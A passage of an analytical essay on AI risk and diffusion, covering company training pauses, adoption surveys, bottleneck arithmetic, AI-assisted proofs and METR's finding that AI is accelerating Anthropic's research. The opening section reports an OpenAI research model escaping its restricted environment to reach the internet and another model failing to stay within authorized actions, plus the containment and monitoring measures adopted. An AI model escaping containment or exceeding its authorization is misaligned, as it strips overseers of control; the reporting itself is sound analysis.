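Developers restricted their systems several times in 2026, even when this was costly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and error (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

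On September 20, one of OpenAI's research models got out of its restricted environment and gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defenses. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on October 1.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most significant. OpenAI had planned to make the model public in October but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI therefore gave up a product, at least for a time, because of the kind of behavior that premise 3 assumes people can control.

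These decisions weaken the case for Swoboda and colleagues' pessimism. They reasoned that companies unwilling to pause in 2023, when AI brought in relatively little money, would not act responsibly when more was at stake. By 2026 the stakes were far higher, yet two leading companies paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals to agree.

However, the training pauses came after systems had escaped their limits, and they lasted days or weeks. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. A leading company loses little by pausing for two weeks if its competitors are only slightly behind, but it could lose its lead if it paused for a year. The events of 2026 therefore don't show what a company would do if making a system safe took much longer than fixing a faulty test environment.

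OpenAI did make some lasting changes. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. The models practice browsing and using applications on a stored copy of the web, and an agent can communicate only with agents the company has approved. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections that start with isolated environments during research, add alignment tests and close monitoring when employees begin using a model, and continue with safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

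This is close to the gradual widening of access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it still widens access. ETV Bharat notes that OpenAI builds many of its new models to power agents that browse the web and run applications. The company's products therefore include the access that it considers too dangerous during training. Permissions can be narrow during development and still become broad once the model is on sale and thousands of businesses decide separately what to connect it to.

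Withdrawing permission can also become harder over time. A company that uses an agent to pay its bills can at first switch it off and give the work back to its accounts department. If the company later closes that department to save money, it will lose the staff who know how to do the work, and switching off the agent would leave suppliers unpaid. The company would still have the right to withdraw permission, but it would be reluctant to do so even if it had begun to doubt the agent and the agent did nothing to resist.

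This makes people's control over whether to automate the whole economy a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because no government or company would ever make that choice in a single decision. Thousands of managers would each decide whether an agent should handle one more task, and most of them might be right that it would do the job well.

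## How fast do people and firms put AI to use?

If thousands of managers must each decide whether to give an AI agent another task, the effects of AI depend partly on how long they take. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend premise 4, that even very capable AI changes the world slowly, without assuming that AI will stop improving. They point out in their September 2025 guide that a new model's performance, whether disappointing or impressive, is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

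### From the laboratory to the office

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four steps, each with its own speed limit. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which more people and firms come to use such products, and it may require changes in organizations, laws and norms.

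Legal work illustrates several delays in developing AI and putting it to use. Researchers tend to crowd into the same few approaches, which slows the search for new methods. Their models do well in exams, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but most of a lawyer's work isn't answering exam questions. A company that turns a model into a legal product also has to make it reliable, because a research tool that sometimes invents precedents is a danger to any lawyer who trusts it. Lawyers then need time to learn which tasks to give it. A firm that bills by the hour earns less from faster work until it changes how it charges, and legislators may have to change the rules about who can give legal advice.

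The later steps also slow the earlier ones, because developers often need to see a product in use before they can improve it. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, compares AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed only three hours of training to play chess better than any human, because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's cars have been in development for about 20 years, because the company has to test each version on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the economy to be more like driving than chess, partly because much of what organizations know is secret or unwritten.

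They think AI spreads most slowly where errors have serious consequences. Nobody can test a complex model in every situation where people will use it, so cautious users wait for a record of safe use, which builds up slowly while few people use the product. Their example is a tool that Epic, a hospital software supplier, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

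The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives figures that fit this pattern. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that diagnose as well as people in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. A programmer can usually test code and undo a mistake, but a doctor who sends a patient with sepsis home may be unable to correct the error. The figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation better than their timescale, because a delay of three to five years is much shorter than the decades they expect.

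### The electric factory

The claim that adoption takes decades comes mostly from history. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building and new routines for the workers, and an owner whose steam engine still ran well had little reason to pay for either.

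The economic historian Paul David documented this delay. According to Buteau's summary of his work in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took about 40 years from the start of the electrical age to supply half. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Paul Krugman, in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, that factories began installing motors in the 1880s but saw no big productivity gains for 30 or 40 years.

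Other technologies have followed the same pattern at different speeds. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. The gains from computing came faster. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to think that AI must take as long as electricity did. Krugman also warns against relying so heavily on electrification, pointing out that the great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies and that the information technology boom ended disappointingly early.

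### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau runs the most useful survey of how quickly firms are adopting AI. Every two weeks, it asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. At first the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". The share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts growth in the second year at 68%.

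In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question to ask about AI use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share of firms reporting AI use jumped to about 18%, largely because a firm that used AI only to draft emails could now say yes. Joining the two series would therefore make the change in wording look like a surge in adoption.

Growth on the new question has been steady. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% between December and early May. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) puts the figure at 22% by July. An increase of four points in eight months is growth of about 35% a year, roughly half the rate in the last year of the old question.

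If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031, a little over eight years after the release of ChatGPT. This measure is very different from the one used for electrification, which looks much slower. A firm counts as using AI if even one employee has asked a chatbot to edit a memo, whereas electricity had to run a great deal of machinery to supply half of factory power.

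Firms do not expect a sudden jump either. A July working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In late 2023, firms overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. But in the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% were using it. Their accuracy suggests that adoption has become fairly predictable, though firms can plan only for AI that they know about.

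Other surveys produce much higher figures because they count different things. Most American firms are very small, and large ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 32%. Individuals also adopt AI without waiting for their employers. Allen reports that about 41% of people in a November 2025 survey used generative AI for work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at work or at home at 62% in May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the highest figure, 88% of surveyed organizations, but adds that their use of AI agents is still at an early stage.

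### Wide use and deep use

Narayanan and Kapoor think that how long people use AI and what they use it for matter more than how many have access to it. For example, most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

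Several surveys of firms and workers measured both kinds of use. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of senior executives. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers business owners who had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training program. These owners are not typical of small-business owners, since they had sought out training. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* gives results for employees. The table also includes a survey of American adults that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

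| Who answered | Any use of AI | Deeper use |
|---|---|---|
| Executives of about 6,000 firms in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% of firms | Executives personally used it for about 1.5 hours a week |
| 2,473 graduates of the Goldman Sachs program, August 2026 | 86% of businesses | 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations |
| Workers at American small businesses | 50% of workers | 6% of users automated workflows with minimal human involvement |
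| American adults, August 2024 | 40% of adults | 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours |

These measures of deeper use are all imperfect. For example, the chief executive of a trucking company may rarely open a chatbot even though the company's software plans every delivery. But the measures differ so much from one another that their agreement is evidence that many people use AI but few have reorganized their work around it.

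Deeper use is growing, however. The executives' average rose by more than half in less than a year, but only from 0.9 hours a week to 1.4. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents reported that AI had any effect on earnings. One year of data can't show whether agents will take time to pay off, as motors did, or whether firms are expanding projects that never will.

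### Users and revenue

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the most misleading popular claim about rapid adoption. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join, and with services that started by invitation or with a small catalog. It also stops after two months, when most users were just curious. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

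The slowdown did not last. In October 2025, a month after the guide appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first two months prove little, but ChatGPT went on to gain users after the initial curiosity had passed.

Their evidence about how people used it is better. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides for itself when to think. This supports their claim that good products matter as much as good models. But it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier for hundreds of millions of people at once, without waiting for them to learn anything new.

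The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) argues that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it runs on computers and networks that people already have, and because anyone who can type or speak can use it. The report estimates that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five years to reach. The reasons are sound, although Anthropic benefits when customers believe this.

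Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people now get access to new capabilities almost instantly, and think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford it, and many had already practiced using it at work or at a friend's house. Now people have to decide whether to use each new AI tool as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel like a tsunami even when most people decide against it.

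They also dispute comparisons with earlier technologies. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three. But computers were expensive, and people who bought one probably used it for many hours. Measured by hours of use, they say, generative AI may have spread much more slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons, and that these became popular in years rather than decades. That is fair for individual users, but the popularity of smartphones is weak evidence of how long a hospital takes to change its procedures.

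*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises the stronger objection that surveys of adults miss software that uses AI models directly, and probably miss the heaviest individual users. A programmer who leaves fifty agents running overnight still counts as one user in a survey.

Revenue reflects more of this heavy use. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put it above $40 billion in August. Axios reported a figure near $70 billion in late September, but its sources were anonymous. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cited a source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July.

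OpenAI's revenue doubled in about the same time that the share of American firms using any AI grew by about a fifth. The two figures cover different customers, since OpenAI also sells to consumers and customers abroad, but such a large difference suggests that many existing customers are spending much more. People who expect rapid change can point to spending and the number of individual users, while skeptics can point to the many firms that use AI lightly or not at all.

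Even Altman said in February 2026 that, given what was possible, diffusion felt "surprisingly slow", according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians in November, Vinsel (2026) said people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable." But skeptics have sometimes read too much into short-term declines. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited a fall in the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work as a sign that demand was flimsy. Later Census figures do not show a continuing decline.

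### AI that installs itself

Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factory around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this possibility as a central point of disagreement about how fast AI will transform society. People who expect rapid change, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, think highly capable systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. People who expect slow change reply that regulation, liability, infrastructure and the difficulty of changing organizations will delay adoption however capable the systems become.

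A firm that hires an accountant gives her a desk, a password and a few weeks to learn how things work, without reorganizing around her. An AI that could read the same files, use the same software and ask colleagues the same questions might start work in much the same way. Firms have to reorganize around today's AI partly because it can do only some of the tasks in a job, so somebody has to divide up the work and check the results. AI may therefore be spreading slowly partly because it is still limited, and a system that could do the whole job might spread much faster.

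*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the related objection that it would hardly be normal for machines to replace human brain power, even if it took decades. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved into work that relied on their brains, but it is unclear what work they would move to if machines replaced brain power too.

Competition could also speed up adoption. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that startups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might adopt AI first and then outcompete more cautious rivals. New firms have no old routines to change and online businesses need no new buildings, so both may be able to adopt AI quickly.

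Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main barriers lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems this causes are obvious. Better equipment already exists, so the delay comes from institutions that struggle to coordinate and reform. They also point out that AI companies have started sending engineers to help customers adopt their products. OpenAI's engineers worked with the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalized advice about pesticides. This shows that AI in 2025 needed engineers to help deploy it, but not that later systems will.

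The argument that adoption will be slow is strongest where someone has to give permission. An AI doctor cannot grant itself a medical license, however quickly it learns a hospital's routines. The argument is weaker in software, marketing and other fields where a firm can change how it works without asking anyone. It is weakest inside AI companies, which can develop a model, build tools with it and use them in their own research before any outside customer decides whether to use it.

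Narayanan has since said more explicitly when the framework applies. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" such as recursive self-improvement, which he said people should take seriously. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

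The adoption data can't settle this, because they all come from systems much weaker than the ones both sides are arguing about. AI models improved a great deal between November 2025 and July 2026, yet the share of firms using them rose by only about half a percentage point a month, so improvements of that size didn't remove the barriers. But if the biggest barrier is that people have to divide up and check an AI's work, adoption could stay slow through many improvements and then speed up once checking was no longer worth the effort. No one could predict that change from surveys taken beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor are developing a system to detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They write that their claims about barriers outside the technology will face a much harder test once agents reach that level.

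## What holds back the effects of very capable AI?

A firm can give AI every task that AI does well and still gain little, because most jobs include steps that AI doesn't speed up. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna designed a vaccine against COVID-19 two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized it eleven months later, after a trial in tens of thousands of people, so an AI that designed the vaccine in a second would have saved only two days.

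A slow step that limits the whole process is a bottleneck, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest as it was. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer doesn't speed up the parts of a program that have to run in sequence.

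| Share of the work that AI speeds up (s) | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AI is fast, making it even faster adds little, while using it for more of the job can add a great deal. People who disagree about how large AI's effects will be therefore often disagree about which steps will still be done without AI, and for how long.

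The formula assumes that the steps stay the same, but better thinking can also reduce the number of slow steps. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI picked candidates that succeeded twice as often, companies would need half as many trials for each new drug, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

### Weak links in the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply similar reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argue that growth may be limited by tasks that are essential but hard to improve. When a task becomes cheap, its share of the economy shrinks, and money and workers move to other tasks. Farming, for example, employed about 40% of American workers in 1900. It now employs fewer than 2% and makes up about 1% of the economy, so doubling farm productivity again would free only about half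 a percent of the country's resources.

How tightly such weak links bind depends on how easily people can replace expensive things with cheap ones. A more general version of the formula takes this into account:

gain = ((1 − s) + s × k^(−r))^(−1/r)

Here s is the share of spending that goes to things AI can produce, and r measures how hard it is to substitute those things for others. If r is 1, people need everything in fixed proportions and the formula is the same as before. With s at 90%, infinitely productive AI would then make the economy ten times as productive. If r is 0.5, the limit is a hundred times, and if r is 0, there is no limit. Nobody knows what r would be in an economy where AI did most of the work, so weak links are a good reason to expect some limit but little help in estimating it.

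The economist Tyler Cowen made a less formal version of the argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a February 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that much of the economy already consists of slow, inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidized by the government, and that their share of the economy grows as everything else gets cheaper. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of regulatory approval would become the constraint. He has guessed that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 40 years, that would make a country about 22% richer than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but not a transformative one.

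The philosopher Magnus Vinding points out that the world economy grew fastest in the 1960s and has grown more slowly since, although computers have become millions of times more powerful. If better information processing were enough for explosive growth, he would expect some sign of it by now. This is good evidence that computing power alone doesn't drive growth. But computers in those decades did only a small share of the tasks in most jobs, and according to the formula, even a huge improvement has little effect when s is small. Advanced AI would be different if it could do most of the tasks that computers left to people.

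### Can AI take over the slow steps?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that, on current trends, the research effort AI can supply grows about 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows about 4%. They accept that experiments, factories and equipment could hold progress back, but they think AI could design more informative experiments, run many at once, replace some with simulations, and direct robots that do physical work and build more robots.

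A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so by the formula AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work. Research in software or theoretical physics might reach that share soon, but developing drugs or power plants would also need capable robots. The first few million robots would have to come from mines and factories that people operate at today's speeds, so even an optimist should expect AI to be able to plan industrial work some time before robots can carry it out.

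Other slow steps exist because people insist on them. The COVID-19 vaccines took about a year, whereas a vaccine usually takes around ten. Most of the time was saved because governments paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and because companies were allowed to run phases of testing side by side instead of one after another. Institutions can therefore remove some bottlenecks quickly when they want to, and Cowen's argument gives this too little weight. But they did so in an emergency, and most countries went back to slower procedures afterward.

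A few delays would remain even if regulators were willing and robots were plentiful. To prove that a cancer treatment keeps people alive for five years, doctors have to wait five years, unless they accept an earlier sign that it is working. Such delays could slow progress in medicine for a long time without slowing it much in other fields.

### More code than software

Software should be one of the easiest fields for AI to speed up, because it requires no factories or clinical trials. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. But releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

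The formula gives a rough idea of what might explain the gap between coding and releases. A 180% increase makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and a 30% increase makes releases 1.3 times as frequent. Those numbers fit if writing code is about 36% of the work of producing a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and fixing problems. If AI sped up none of that, even instant coding would make releases only 1.56 times as frequent.

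The gap between releases and downloads has a different cause. People have only so much time for new apps, and a program that does the same thing as ten others may get no users. This limits the benefit of having more software, but downloads are an incomplete measure of that benefit because they don't include tools that a hospital writes for its own staff or improvements to programs people already have.

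The study is good evidence of present bottlenecks, but the share of work that AI speeds up can grow. An agent that can test its own code and respond to a reviewer's objections speeds up some of the remaining 64%. This may already be happening at some companies, although activity is still a poor measure of progress. Anthropic wrote in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

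### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics has even fewer physical bottlenecks than software. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and computers can check proofs written in a formal language. If AI can transform any field quickly, mathematics is a good candidate.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, and had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims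 to have solved the two that require disproving smoothness. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours. Checking the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step, took another 17 hours.

The result is not officially accepted. Many people consider it credible, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. It is also unclear how much the AI's result depended on human work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with help from both companies' AI. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see that work before it was made public. It also said it could not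 rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

On November 20, after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's Claude, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic had said it didn't expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search toward a promising approach and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the work.

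This proof is better supported. The day after the announcement, two organizations that specialize in Lean, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, said they had independently reviewed the code and were confident it was correct (Business Today, *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*). Their endorsement covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general version. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on November 22 that nobody outside the team had yet checked a Navier–Stokes claim made the same day as Alpöge's.

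Neither proof has clearly changed anything outside mathematics. Engineers already solve the Navier–Stokes equations approximately on computers when they design aircraft, and a proof that some special flow breaks down doesn't make their calculations for a wing wrong. IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the hypothesis "has no immediate practical applications". One reason is that people already had methods that work without a proof. Encryption software, for example, finds the large prime numbers it needs with fast tests that are almost never wrong.

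Mathematics can take a long time to become useful. RSA, a widely used encryption method from 1977, relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the 18th century. A few weeks or months is therefore too short a time to judge the practical value of these proofs, but their effects so far do show that a historic advance in one field can leave everyday life unchanged.

In mathematics, AI has moved the bottleneck from finding proofs to understanding them. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, he puts the full proof at more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth if no person has read it in full. It settles the many published results that assumed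 the hypothesis was true, but it may not give people the new ideas they hoped for from a solution.

The number of results is also growing quickly. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, so this work didn't need thousands of agents. Lean can check the manuscripts that someone has translated into it, but mathematicians still have to read the rest. People need to understand a proof only if they want to build on it themselves. An AI could use a result that no mathematician had read. Human understanding would then no longer slow research, but people might lose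 track of what that research meant.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, so AI progress could keep accelerating before most of the economy has changed at all. Whether it does depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research but needs 1.5 times as much work to build as the one before. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 2, or nine months, and the one after that just under seven. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. If each generation instead needs three times as much work as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI keeps getting better at research. Bottlenecks would slow progress in the first case too. If a tenth of the original work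 consists of waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, research can never become more than ten times as fast, and the generations will eventually start taking longer again.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad expects growth to run into limits of this kind, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of components on a chip at the usual rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that physical resources are limited, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement in what programs can do. These are strong reasons to doubt that self-improvement could continue through many orders of magnitude, but weaker reasons to doubt a few years of rapid growth. The chip industry took more than 40 years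 to increase its research staff 18-fold, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply that AI could supply a comparable increase in under a year.

The economist Tom Cunningham and co-authors have modeled how AI might accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Such models require estimates of how much of the research AI speeds up and how fast returns diminish, and AI companies have the best data on both.

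Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's February case that risks from automated research were low. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold, and in September it reported no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

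METR's larger investigation, published on the same day in November, was the one that found Anthropic's progress running at about twice its earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, including evidence that Anthropic redacted. The estimates below also come from accounts of the report by Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

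| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2 times, with 1.3 to 3 plausible |
| Growth in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from different ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Result when METR included other companies' models | 1.4 times |
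| Anthropic's own estimate in September, with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |

All of these estimates suggest some acceleration, but its size is very uncertain. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from the company increasing its training computing power faster than before. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but they don't account for how long it has lasted. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is redacted.

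Benchmarks may also exaggerate the change because they consist mostly of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. Anthropic's earlier scores may also have understated its progress, which would make the recent improvement look larger.

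Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. Those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

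Still, the formula shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could only double the company's research speed, if AI speeds up about 55% of the work. At that share, even infinitely fast AI would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2 times. For research to go ten times as fast, AI that speeds up tasks twelvefold would have to cover about 98% of the work. Forecasts that extend the recent acceleration therefore depend on AI taking over more kinds of research, because doing the same tasks faster would add very little.

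People still do some of the most important work. METR heard that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that in METR's view AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", but that the pace could accelerate further by default. METR found no bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months. This counts against Thorstad's prediction in the short run, but METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its finding.

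On November 10, in a filing ahead of its stock market debut, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The determination is therefore partly a forecast, and a company about to sell shares has mixed motives for making one. It must warn investors of risks, but they may also like to hear that its AI is helping to build better AI.

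Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, so neither customer surveys nor tests of its public products could have detected those models' effect. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump with the Mythos models. Bottlenecks in hospitals and factories may still delay the resulting systems' economic effects, but they don't slow the research itself, so the first outside users could receive a system far more capable than the one they had just learned to manage.

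## If AI's influence is limited, is it safe?

The virus that causes COVID-19 has no intelligence, money or allies, yet the pandemic killed at least seven million people. Something can do enormous harm without power. This is a problem for the last step of the skeptical argument, from AI having little effect to AI being safe. Even if intelligence brings little power, people are hard to persuade, AI acts only where people let it, and it changes the world slowly, a skeptic would still have to show that nothing terrible can happen within those limits.

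### Destruction and control

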